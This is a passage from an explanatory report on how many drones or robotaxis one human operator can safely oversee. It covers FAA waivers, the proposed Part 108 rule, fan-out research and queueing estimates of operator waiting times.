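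The waiver doesn't list the commands that Wing's pilots use, but UPS's exemption lists those for the Matternet drones it flies. The pilot can order a drone to hold, reverse course, resume its flight or make an emergency landing. If a helicopter flies towards the route, for example, it first appears on the pilot's display as a blue icon, which turns white if the helicopter is heading for the zone around the drone. Once the helicopter is inside that zone, the icon turns yellow and the system says "caution". If the system predicts that the two aircraft will come within 250 feet vertically and 2,000 feet horizontally of each other, the icon turns red, the system gives a spoken warning, and the pilot must manoeuvre.

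Choosing from four commands takes less time and skill than steering, and Skydio's software reduces the work further by letting pilots pause, lower or recall all their drones with a single click. That click takes as long for 40 drones as for four, so the ratio hardly matters for this task. A shared command helps less when two drones have different problems. If a helicopter is approaching one drone while another has a failing battery, recalling both might send the first across the helicopter's path, so the pilot has to consider each drone separately.

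Software has also taken over some of the coordination between companies. In July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver in the same airspace around Dallas, using software that exchanges and adjusts planned routes to keep their drones apart. Their pilots don't have to call each other. Raju counted six companies with active or planned drone deliveries in Dallas by May 2026. Without the software, each new company would have added to every pilot's work, even if the ratio stayed the same.

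### Approving software that keeps changing

The FAA's approach depends on the approved system staying much as it was when the agency examined it, which is difficult with software. According to Raju's presentation, Wing develops its software on a monthly cycle and has an approved process for changes to keep up. Zipline also lists a process for managing changes among its key approvals.

The waivers include several rules meant to control changes. Zipline may fly only the make and model in its application, and must request an amendment to change its procedures in a way that conflicts with that application. Software upgrades count as maintenance, after which each drone must pass a test flight under the ordinary rules, within sight and one at a time, before it can fly under the waiver. Read literally, this rule would require ten test flights a month for a monthly upgrade to ten drones, and 50 for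 the 50 drones in Wing's summer waiver.

These test flights can show that a drone still takes off, follows its route and lands, but not how a pilot copes when ten upgraded drones send alerts at once, because only one is in the air. A new version that sends twice as many alerts would pass the test and still double part of the pilot's work, with the ratio unchanged. The companies' processes for approving changes would catch this only if they measure workload, and the published waivers don't mention measuring it.

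Companies complain instead about having to repeat the approval process. In its recommendations to regulators, Zipline asks them not to restart it for every new deployment, and argues that safety improves with standardisation and repetition. The argument is reasonable, because a company learns more from running the same procedure at 50 sites than from negotiating a slightly different one at each. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would replace much of this case-by-case approval with general requirements.

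### Why 1:32 and 1:43 are not comparable

Wing's 32 drones per pilot is a maximum, while Waymo's 43 cars per agent is an average. A Wing pilot with 33 drones in the air would exceed the limit even if the workload were light. No rule sets a minimum or maximum for Waymo's ratio.

The two figures also cover different machines, since Wing's includes only drones in flight and Waymo's includes parked cars. If half of Wing's drones could fly at once, as Amazon's can in Baton Rouge, Wing would own 64 drones for each pilot at the limit. Waymo has roughly 23 cars under way per agent, assuming a speed of 15 mph. Wing's pilot therefore has about 40% more machines than Waymo's agent if only those under way are counted, and about 50% more if all are.

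Trips take different amounts of time too. Wing's drone cruises at 104 km/h and delivers up to 10 km away, so a long round trip takes about 12 minutes. A pilot who always had 32 drones in the air would oversee 160 such flights an hour, compared with about 34 rides an hour for each Waymo agent. But on most of those flights, the pilot only watches for alerts.

Another difference is that the drone pilot is responsible for all 32 flights, including those that never raise an alert, whereas a Waymo agent deals only with cars that send a help request. Wing's ratio leaves out the ground crews at its launch sites, just as Waymo's leaves out its field staff.

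Drones and robotaxis also need help for different reasons and can wait different lengths of time for it. A drone on a planned route 200 feet up meets no roadworks or cyclists, so it may need a person less often than a car does. But a car that stops for an odd set of cones can usually stay there for ten minutes, and the main harm is annoyance. Amazon's drone has a range of about 15 minutes' flight. If it hovered over a garden for ten minutes while a pilot dealt with other drones, it might not have enough power left to get home.

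## The FAA's proposed rule for drones beyond visual line of sight

The FAA negotiated Wing's and Zipline's ratios one approval at a time. On 7 August 2025 it proposed a new Part 108 of its regulations, with general rules for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the pilot cannot see the drone directly. The proposal caps the number of drones that some companies may fly, but sets no general limit on how many one person may oversee. Each manufacturer would state a ratio for its model, companies would have to keep each person's workload safe, and the FAA would decide case by case whether to approve proposals to fly several drones. The proposed rules were not yet law in early December 2026.

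The main argument for the change is that waivers become impractical as operations grow. The Pilot Institute, a drone training company, writes that one pipeline operator may need 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections running, while a single certificate under Part 108 could cover them all. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, called the current situation "a little bit of the Wild West".

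### From the pilot to the company

Part 108 would move legal responsibility for a flight from the remote pilot in command to the operator, which is usually a company. The FAA reasons in the proposal's preamble that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones fly themselves more.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two new positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including proper staff training and keeping the drones within their operating limits. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) cites § 108.305 for this role, while the Pilot Institute cites § 108.35. A flight coordinator, under § 108.310, would have tactical oversight of the drones in the air and step in when necessary.

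If a delivery drone reports a failing motor, the coordinator orders it to land. The supervisor doesn't take part, but is responsible for having given the coordinator enough training and few enough drones to notice the alert in time.

The coordinator would have few or no manual controls, an arrangement the FAA calls "simplified user interaction". The software would keep the drone stable in wind and through malfunctions, and the coordinator would give it general commands. Wing's pilots already work this way, so for the large delivery companies the rule would change the job's legal status more than the work.

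Neither position would require a pilot certificate. According to the Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the make and model of drone, and five hours in every 12 months to stay current. The Pilot Institute mentions no requirement that any of those hours involve overseeing several drones at once, and five hours with one drone would be poor preparation for overseeing 40. The Transportation Security Administration would also vet people in both positions, with checks that may include fingerprints and criminal records.

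An advantage of Part 108 is that the company that chose the ratio would answer for it. Under current rules, a pilot who has to watch 30 drones answers for all 30 flights, even though the pilot probably didn't choose that number. But certificated pilots have a personal reason to refuse more drones, because they can lose their certificates. Coordinators have no certificate to lose, so they may find it harder to say no to an employer.

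### Who decides how many drones one coordinator oversees

The most direct limit is in § 108.210(b). According to Nilsson's summary, a company may not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage, both in normal conditions and in emergencies, as judged by FAA-approved standards. If a coordinator can manage 40 drones in normal conditions but only 12 in an emergency, the company can't base the number it assigns on normal conditions alone.

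Manufacturers would set the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. According to the Pilot Institute, § 108.720 would require the instructions for each drone model to state this ratio, along with the model's procedures and limitations. The FAA would also evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones "on a case-by-case basis", according to its fact sheet. The fact sheet doesn't explain what evidence a company would have to supply, or whether the FAA would still review a company that stayed within the manufacturer's ratio.

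Under these limits, the number of drones one coordinator may oversee could depend on where they fly. Suppose a manufacturer states a ratio of 1:40. A company flying the drone over farmland, where a coordinator can comfortably manage 40, could assign all 40. If a coordinator could safely manage only 15 over a city with frequent helicopter traffic, a company flying there could assign only that many, even though the instructions allow 40. An FAA inspector could show that a coordinator had exceeded the manufacturer's limit by counting 41 drones, but to act against the city company for assigning 16, the inspector would first have to establish that 15 was the safe limit.

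Manufacturers also have a reason to state a high ratio, because a drone that needs fewer coordinators costs less to run. Wing and Zipline design and fly their own drones, so they would save on staff if their own instructions allowed a higher ratio. As a check, the proposal would require manufacturers to test their aircraft against industry standards that the FAA has accepted, keep the test data and give the agency access to it. The reliability of a stated ratio would depend on whether those tests include a person overseeing that many drones, or only the drones.

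This arrangement gives the FAA less detail about each operation than a waiver does, but it makes the ratio easier to reuse. UPS had to show the agency that its radar, display and pilots worked together on particular routes. Under Part 108, a manufacturer could establish a ratio once, and every buyer could start from it. The FAA would still approve each area of operation, including its boundaries, launch sites and approximate number of daily flights, so it could notice if a buyer planned to fly somewhere unusually difficult.

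### When a coordinator is needed, and for how long

The fact sheet lists the supervisor and flight coordinator positions under certified operators, the more closely regulated of two groups. But the agricultural pilots' association NAAA reads the proposal as requiring both from every operator, including those with only a permit. The Pilot Institute reports an exception for recreational flyers, who would not need a supervisor but would have to keep the drone within 10 nautical miles of the flight coordinator.

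The draft is less clear about whether a highly automated fleet would always need a coordinator. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the draft inconsistent about supervision. They read it as allowing a single supervisor to oversee a fleet in selected cases, such as when the system has passed a validation check or when the company employs a coordinator. If the validation check alone were enough, the fleet would have no coordinator, and a ratio of drones to coordinators would be meaningless for it. The FAA would need to settle this in the final text, since the companies with the most automated drones are also likely to want the highest ratios.

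According to the Pilot Institute, § 108.330 would limit operations staff to 14 hours of work a day and 50 hours a week. It would also require 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24 hours and at least one day off a week. Keeping one coordinator's post filled for all 168 hours of the week would therefore take at least 3.4 people, compared with 4.2 if each worked 40 hours, as Cruise's assistants did.

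The duty limits don't reduce the number of drones a coordinator may oversee as a shift goes on. If a coordinator can safely manage 30 drones at nine in the morning but only 20 at ten at night, the limits still permit the late shift, and only the general duty in § 108.210(b) would prohibit the company from assigning all 30 then.

An inspector could at least work out the ratios for a past day from a company's records, which would have to include the date, time, duration and names of the designated staff for every flight. If one coordinator's name appeared on 26 flights under way at 2:10 pm, the ratio at that moment was at least 1:26. But the FAA would probably have to ask for these records, because the fact sheet doesn't list staffing among the data that companies would report routinely.

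### Caps on active drones

Part 108 would create two kinds of authorisation. Permits would cover lower-risk operations, and the FAA says it could issue them promptly. Certificates would cover operations with larger fleets, heavier drones or faster drones, and the FAA would review these operations more thoroughly and monitor them more closely afterwards.

Each permit covers one type of work and lasts 24 months. The Pilot Institute gives the following caps.

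| Permit | Section | Most active drones | Heaviest drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | § 108.440 | 100 | 55 lb |
| Agriculture | § 108.445 | 10 (DroneLife gives 25) | 1,320 lb |
| Aerial surveying | § 108.450 | 25 | 110 lb |
| Civic interest, such as disaster response | § 108.455 | 25 | 110 lb |
| Training | § 108.460 | 10 | 1,320 lb |
| Demonstrations | § 108.465 | 50 | 110 lb |
| Flight tests | § 108.470 | No cap | 1,320 lb |
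| Recreation | § 108.475 | 1 | 55 lb |

The caps are generally lower for drones that could do more harm in a crash. A delivery company may fly ten times as many drones as a training school, but the school's drones may weigh up to 24 times as much. Weight doesn't explain every difference, though. Surveying and demonstration drones have the same weight limit, but a demonstration permit allows twice as many.

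The effect of the caps depends heavily on what counts as an active drone. DroneLife describes them as limits on drones operated concurrently, while the FAA's fact sheet refers to limited "fleet size". If only drones in use at the same time count, a delivery company could own 200 and fly 100 while the rest charge, without needing a certificate. The same company would need one if the cap covers every drone assigned to the operation.

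A cap of 100 drones in the air would leave plenty of room for growth. A company that kept 100 drones up for 14 hours a day, on 20-minute flights, could make 4,200 flights a day. Zipline makes about 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide. Most of today's drone delivery businesses could therefore stay under the permit's cap, and would need a certificate only for other reasons, such as the weight of their drones or where they fly.

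Population density will probably be the main factor in whether a company needs a certificate or only a permit. The FAA proposes five density categories, and permits cover only the first three. Category 4, which the Pilot Institute describes as flying within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people, requires a certificate. A company with five drones in a dense suburb could therefore need a certificate, while a company with 90 drones over scattered villages might not.

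According to DroneLife (2025), there are four types of certificate, for package delivery, agriculture, surveying and civic interest. They generally lift the cap on the number of drones a company can fly, but not the limit on what each coordinator can safely manage. In return, the company must run a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and correcting hazards before they cause an accident.

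### Why a fleet cap is not an operator ratio

Suppose a company's delivery permit lets it fly 100 drones at once, and the drones' manufacturer states a ratio of 1:20. The table shows three evenings.

| Drones in the air | Coordinators on duty | Within the cap of 100? | Within the ratio of 1:20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 2 | Yes | No, it is 1:50 |
| 120 | 12 | No | Yes, it is 1:10 |

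On the second evening, the company has not broken any fleet cap, but each coordinator looks after 50 drones, a problem that hiring more coordinators would solve. On the third, each coordinator looks after only 10, but the company has exceeded its permit, and hiring more coordinators would not change that.

The cap limits how much a company can do before the FAA examines it more closely. It also limits the traffic over a town and the number of drones that one faulty software update could affect, and it would do so even if the drones needed no human attention. The ratio limits how thinly the company spreads its coordinators' attention, and it would matter as much to a company with 40 drones as to one with 4,000.

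If a company is flying 100 drones with five coordinators and two go home ill, the cap remains at 100 but the ratio allows only 60, so 40 drones have to land. With a certificate, the company could fly 1,000 drones if it had 50 coordinators.

At the 1:100 ratio that Zipline lists among its approvals, one coordinator could oversee every drone a delivery permit allows, so the permit's limit on fleet size would in practice also limit that person's workload. Wing's paid deliveries in the United States are limited to 32 drones per pilot, and at that ratio the same fleet would need four people.

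### What pilots and the industry told the FAA

The FAA received about 3,100 comments by October 2025. More than half discussed right of way, according to the agency's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Drones currently have to yield to all crewed aircraft. Under proposed § 108.195(a)(2), they would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

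AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 pilots and owners of general aviation aircraft, opposes this. It wants to keep the existing principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way, and to require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. Pilots can yield only to drones they have seen, and small drones are hard to spot from a moving cockpit.

Helicopter operators object to a related proposal that would give drones right of way within 50 feet of structures such as power lines. The FAA reasons that crewed aircraft rarely fly there. The helicopter association VAI responds in *Part 108* that a small sample of its members flew more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures, including over 25,000 within 50 feet. These members are utility helicopter operators, who fly near structures more than most pilots do, but they are also the ones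 the drones would meet.

Daleo reported in *Flying* that the Air Line Pilots Association shares the general aviation groups' fear that the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed the airline pilots' comments and warned of new dangers to commercial planes and emergency aircraft. The business aviation group NBAA (2025), which represents more than 11,000 companies, was more supportive and called the proposal "foundational" to bringing drones into shared airspace.

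The drone industry mostly wants the rule soon. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* argues that the "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has enabled some useful projects but made it hard for companies to expand. At FAA listening sessions in January 2026, manufacturers and industry associations generally supported equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Some warned that prescriptive requirements would hold back a fast-changing industry and asked for performance standards that don't name a technology. The same reasoning would favour the proposal's flexible limit on coordinators over a fixed ratio.

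The pilots' main objection is that, outside the busier airspace and densest areas, the proposal doesn't require drones to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. If a crop duster without a transmitter crosses a drone's route, the coordinator may get no alert and see nothing on the screen. Under Zipline's waiver, observers on the ground watch the sky for such aircraft. Replacing them with electronic detection saves a good deal of labour, but giving each coordinator fewer drones, or even just one, wouldn't supply the missing information.

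### The reopened comments and the missed deadline

The FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days on 28 January 2026. It asked seven questions about devices that make aircraft electronically visible, including how soon cheaper alternatives to the standard transmitter could reach the market and whether a device should warn the pilot when it fails. The agency said it would disregard comments on anything else, which excluded arguments for a numerical limit on drones per coordinator or a clearer rule on when a coordinator is needed.

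The FAA published its proposal almost 11 months after the September 2024 deadline set by Congress. A White House order of June 2025 called for a final rule within nine months. Daleo noted that reopening the comment period made that target harder to meet. On 10 July 2026, the final rule went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations for the White House.

The FAA also missed Congress's deadline of 16 months after the proposal, which fell on 7 December 2026. The rule was still under review the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

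On the day of the deadline, AUVSI urged the administration to publish the rule, and its vice president Scott Shtofman stressed that companies with existing waivers need a way to move to the new system. Nilsson writes that current approvals would remain valid only for a transition period that the FAA decides. Wing, for example, has a US limit of 32 drones per pilot for paid deliveries. A separate waiver, valid until September 2029, allows it 100 per pilot but excludes paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. Ratios that the FAA has already approved might carry over, or companies might have to justify them again under the new standards. Until the final rule takes effect, the existing waivers and exemptions set how many drones each pilot may fly.

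## How many machines one person can attend to

Under the FAA's proposal, a company could not assign a flight coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage. Applying the rule requires an estimate of that limit, which researchers have tried to provide since the early 2000s. They call it fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle before their performance drops. Estimates range from about four to about a hundred, mostly because the studies looked at different kinds of work.

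### Time alone and time with help

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a simple robot that travels in whatever direction a person sets and stops at the first tree or rock. The person sets a course, does something else, and comes back when the robot needs a new one. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working again. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such robots that would fill all of one person's time:

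FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 1,170 seconds (19.5 minutes) before it needs help, and an agent then spends 30 seconds on it. Each car takes 30 seconds of the agent's time every 20 minutes, so one agent could serve at most 1,170 ÷ 30 + 1 = 40 cars. If the agent needs 60 seconds each time, the maximum falls to 20.5, or 20 whole cars. It falls by the same amount if help still takes 30 seconds but cars need it after only 585 seconds.

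An agent with 40 of these cars would be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would allow the agent 28 cars at 30 seconds each, or 14 at 60 seconds each.

The maximum also depends on what counts as working acceptably. A robotaxi that has to keep moving towards its destination fails as soon as it stops at some cones. If it only has to avoid endangering anyone, it can wait at the kerb for ten minutes, so the same agent could look after many more cars. Olsen and Goodrich wanted to know how much useful work a person could get from a group of robots, so their fan-out is closer to a staffing figure than to a safety limit. They also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect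 time, which raises fan-out without getting more done.

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of machines. If having 40 cars stretched the agent's 30 seconds to 45, the maximum would be 27. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. They suspect that the effort of understanding each new situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. Agents at robotaxi companies don't have to choose, because software sends them the next car. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may make the situation harder to understand, since the person doesn't know why that machine was selected.

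The measured number of machines one person can attend to depends heavily on the task. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how to measure this number in practice. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), volunteers gained little from having more than about eight simulated robots in a search task, and the researchers suspected that the number would be different for another task.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to robots learning four tasks. In one task a robot needed 21 seconds of human help in 2,472 seconds, and in another 42 seconds in 1,365. Ten robots would therefore take up 8.5% of one operator's time in the first task and 30.8% in the second. At those rates, about 118 robots in the first task or 32 in the second would fully occupy the operator. The paper's estimate comes from tests of single robots, and the paper includes a warning that such averages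 put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

### Waiting and noticing late

The basic formula assumes that a person helps each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine waits (WT):

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may have to wait because the person is helping another one or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each robotaxi in the example waits 10 seconds in a queue and another 20 before anyone notices it, the maximum number per agent falls from 40 to 20.5, the same drop as from doubling the time the agent spends helping each one.

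| Attention needed each time | Maximum with no waiting | Maximum with 30 seconds' waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40 | 20.5 |
| 60 seconds | 20.5 | 14 |

These delays lower the maximum even though they don't make the agent busier, because the formula counts the time a car spends waiting the same way as the time the agent spends helping it. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles an agent could control.

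In an experiment to measure how long the delays are, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. They were students and military personnel, most with some piloting experience. They had to get the drones to their targets on time in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used a plain table of the schedule, three used a graphic timeline, and three used a timeline with the computer's suggestions for avoiding busy periods. The other three had software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

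Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in queues, but 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Late noticing made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including these delays cut the calculated maximum number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

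Even the most automated version lost 36%. The group that got suggestions struggled most because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The researchers acknowledge that three people per version is too few to rank the designs, but the experiment shows that a tool meant to prevent overload can add to it.

A robotaxi may have to wait while its remote agent answers other requests, but the agent usually doesn't have to spot the problem, because the car's software detects it and sends a request. The software can also miss a problem, as when Waymo's cars mistook closed freeway lanes for open ones and sent no request. A drone pilot who watches the airspace can lose time both by noticing a problem late and by being busy with another drone.

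### Six pilots and up to 96 drones

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues at Oregon State University tested the common belief that pilots perform worse as they oversee more drones (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, 2024). They worked with Wing, using its delivery simulator and certificated pilots. They expected the number of drones to make no difference and concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory".

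Seven pilots took part, but the researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. Each pilot first spent an hour overseeing about 30 delivery drones that flew around Dallas from either 10 or 24 launch sites. Later the same day, they oversaw an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96, from 24 sites for another hour. In both sessions, one crewed aircraft came near the drones during one ten-minute stretch, and two came near during another. Near the end, the weather worsened enough that the pilot should have paused deliveries.

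Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscles, and software turned the data into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 meant overload. The average scores were 28.5 and 29.4 in the sessions with fewer drones and 29.2 in the session with more. The pilots rated their own workload slightly lower the second time. They answered 93% of questions about the situation correctly with fewer drones and 96% with more.

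The researchers had also built a computer model of the job, which predicted far higher scores, 78 with fewer drones and 92 with more. For routine monitoring they assumed that workload follows w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n), where a is the workload of watching one drone and n is the number of drones. People scan a large group more efficiently than a small one, so under this formula going from 30 drones to 76 raises workload by only about 17%. The pilots' measured workload didn't rise even that much.

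The likely reason is that the pilots did very little with individual drones. Software assigned and flew the deliveries. Pilots could pause new departures, which takes one command whether 30 drones are flying or 90. Their main job was to watch a map for crewed aircraft, and the area they watched stayed the same size. With more drones in the air, the share of their glances that went to that map rose from 44% to 54%, while the share that went to the display of Wing's drones fell from 23% to 19%. If each extra drone needs almost no attention, fan-out is very large.

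The design also favoured finding no difference, because the session with more drones always came second, when the pilots knew what to expect. Several said they had been unsure the first time. Six people are also too few to rule out a modest effect. When two crewed aircraft appeared, workload rose slightly but reliably with the number of drones, though it stayed far from overload.

The pilots answered a high share of questions correctly, but half the questions came in quiet periods, when "no" or the name of any aircraft on the map was enough. When the weather changed in the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries by the next relevant question, more than two minutes later, and three still had not after more than five minutes. In the second session, only one was late. The pilots' usual tools can't show invented weather, so the change appeared as new text on a slide, and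 they might have done better at work. But they missed it with about 30 drones in the air, less than half the number they later handled, which supports the researchers' view that the number of drones wasn't the main difficulty.

### Where lower limits come from

NASA researchers at Langley, working with the Florida Institute of Technology, reached a much lower figure. Aerospace America reports that they ran simulations in which people supervised several aircraft, and showed operators static mock-ups of a screen displaying ten. The operators expected the amount of information to distract them from the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

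A consultant who heard the presentation took the result as the first practical limit, with more than four aircraft "problematic". Opinions about still pictures are weak evidence for such a limit. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, cautioned that the results may not apply to all drone operations, because the number of aircraft one person can handle depends on what the operator has to do. Sadler and Brandt, also at NASA, similarly say it depends largely on the level of automation and the task load.

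Another Oregon State University experiment shows that the task can matter more than the number of drones. *Drones for disaster response* describes pilots who successfully supervised four drones even in complex situations. They did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at once from distant places.

Some problems multiply with the number of drones. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana, Rorie and colleagues, 2022), pilots responded to sudden no-fly zones that forced several delivery drones to change route at once. Pilots nearly always avoided the zones, with or without automated help, but the help made them faster and lowered the workload they reported. Because of the pandemic, they gave spoken instructions to a researcher at the controls, so their response times include time spent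 talking.

Software can also let one instruction cover a whole group. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a military exercise in which a planner can order surveillance of a building and the system assigns drones with the right cameras. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the supervisor directs missions and leaves most individual robots to the software, so the figure of 100 doesn't mean that anyone could understand 100 separate emergencies.

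### Several operators sharing many aircraft

NASA also sponsors a working group on "m:N" operations, in which m people share N aircraft. According to *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, pilots' workload and awareness have generally been sensitive to N, but the group suspects the real cause is the number of exceptions that need a person.

In normal service, the number of aircraft and the number of times they need help rise together. If each aircraft needs help once in ten hours, ten aircraft need help once an hour and 40 need it four times an hour. The Wing experiment separated the two by giving pilots the same number of planned events with 30 drones as with 76. It therefore supports the group's suspicion, but it doesn't show that a pilot could cope if two and a half times as many drones had two and a half times as many failing motors.

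Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), written by the firm that helps run the group, describes NASA Langley's plan for pilots to share aircraft. When an aircraft develops a fault, its pilot can hand it over to someone who can concentrate on it. Suppose a pilot can oversee either 12 healthy drones or one faulty one, and only one drone fails at a time. Two pilots could then safely fly 13 drones between them, because if one fails, one pilot takes it and the other oversees the remaining 12. Ten pilots could fly 109. The ratio improves from 1:6.5 to nearly 1:11, even though each pilot can oversee no more drones than before.

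Handovers take time because the new pilot has to understand a situation that someone else was following. Adding a second operator can also cause confusion. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the group that this had happened in some operations because the roles were less clearly defined.

At the same meeting, Adams said that the need to communicate changed workload and performance more than the number of drones did. Yet the Wing pilots in her experiment didn't talk to staff at the launch sites, although they normally would. NASA and the air taxi company Wisk have simulated a job with much more talking. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes how a supervisor of three aircraft spoke directly with air traffic controllers while researchers measured response times, awareness and workload. Having to hold three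 conversations may leave a person with less attention to spare than watching 76 drones without talking to anyone.

### Too little to do

An operator with little to do may lose vigilance, psychologists' term for the ability to keep watching for rare events. Cummings and Mitchell write that people lose track of a situation when they are overloaded, but also when too little work makes them bored and complacent. The NASA-sponsored group wants to find the fewest people who can oversee a fleet without overload or underload, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*.

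The two experiments give some evidence of the problem, though neither separates boredom from other causes. Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as late noticing only when the participant wasn't working on anything else, and these delays averaged more than four minutes. But they were longer in the busier sessions, so some participants may have been overwhelmed rather than bored. In the Wing experiment, workload briefly fell into the underload range late in the session with more drones. The pilots who missed the weather change had been watching for over 50 minutes, but the researchers didn't test whether they would have noticed it sooner at the start.

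Overseeing fewer drones can make it harder for a pilot to stay alert. Suppose one delivery flight in 2,000 requires the pilot to act. A pilot who always has 32 drones in the air, or about 160 flights an hour, would have to act about once every 12.5 hours. With four drones, that falls to about once every 100 hours. A pilot with four drones has more time to watch each one, but may go weeks without having to act.

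Regulators at the 2025 meeting concluded that people who supervise highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to stay aware of the situation, and that this need affects the ratio. The tasks would have to involve the flights, since doing paperwork in quiet hours doesn't make a pilot more likely to see an approaching helicopter.

Idle time is much less dangerous for robotaxi agents who only answer requests. Each request arrives with a signal and pictures of the scene, so an agent who has been idle for 20 minutes doesn't have to discover that something is wrong. The idle time under California's abandoned 1:5 ratio would have been expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily have slowed the agents' answers. The same idle time could be a safety problem for staff who watch the vehicles continuously. Drone pilots get alerts too, but they also have to notice problems the software misses.

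### From the simulator to emergencies and the law

Some of these findings should carry over to real operations, where people also need time to understand an unfamiliar problem. The speed at which people notice trouble is less likely to carry over, because volunteers in a one-hour experiment expect something to happen and a pilot in the ninth hour of an uneventful shift may not. The FAA's proposal would allow 14-hour working days.

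The Wing experiment also left out the pilots' most drastic decision, an order to land immediately, because pilots rarely use it and the researchers wanted less variation in the results. That made sense for studying routine monitoring, but pilots would need that order in an emergency. A company could get better evidence by inserting simulated faults into ordinary training shifts without warning and timing the responses of pilots with 10, 30 and 90 drones.

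None of these studies supports a particular legal ratio. Every participant in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment supervised four drones, so the maximums were calculated from the formula, not observed. Adams and colleagues tested up to 96 drones and found no number at which performance dropped, so their results can't show whether a pilot's limit should be 32 drones or 100, both of which the FAA has approved for Wing.

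A robotaxi company could work out a limit from its own records of how often cars need help, how long agents take and how long cars wait. An agent with 43 cars, Waymo's ratio in February 2026, would stay below the 70% mark only if each car took less than 59 seconds of attention an hour. The limit would hold for that company's cars, software and streets, and the company would need to recalculate it when any of them changed.

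Aviation regulators have mostly used the research to decide what to ask companies. ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance that works for the FAA, studied pilots with several drones to inform the agency's rules. In July 2025, Tim Beglau of the FAA told the NASA-sponsored group that the agency had turned such research into a checklist for Part 108. The agency had looked at how people and software handle emergencies, how they share information and how closely a person must monitor each aircraft. European regulators set the ratio for each operation based on a risk assessment and the expected workload, including in emergencies. According to Aptima, the ratio is typically 1:4, though some operators reach 1:10.

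## What happens when many machines need help at once

An agent who can keep up with 40 cars on average may still fall behind if ten of them stop in the same minute. Fan-out, load and the ratio all describe averages. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how long cars wait when their requests bunch together.

### One operator for 20 cars, or ten for 200

Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to decide how many people they need. The transport researcher Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to the remote operators of driverless cars. The formula starts from the demand A, the number of operators that the requests would keep busy on average. If c operators are on duty, the probability P that a new request has to wait is

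P = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (A^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − A)

The average wait, counting immediate answers as zero, is P × session length ÷ (c − A).

Suppose each car spends 3% of its time in a session with an operator, sessions average 45 seconds, and each operator covers 20 cars. Cruise's 2023 figures for session time and staffing were close to these. Suppose too that requests arrive independently and at random, and that session lengths vary randomly around the average. Twenty cars then keep one operator busy 60% of the time (20 × 0.03 = 0.6).

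| Operators | Cars | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60% | 68 seconds |
| 2 | 40 | 45% | 25 seconds |
| 5 | 100 | 24% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 10% | 1 second |

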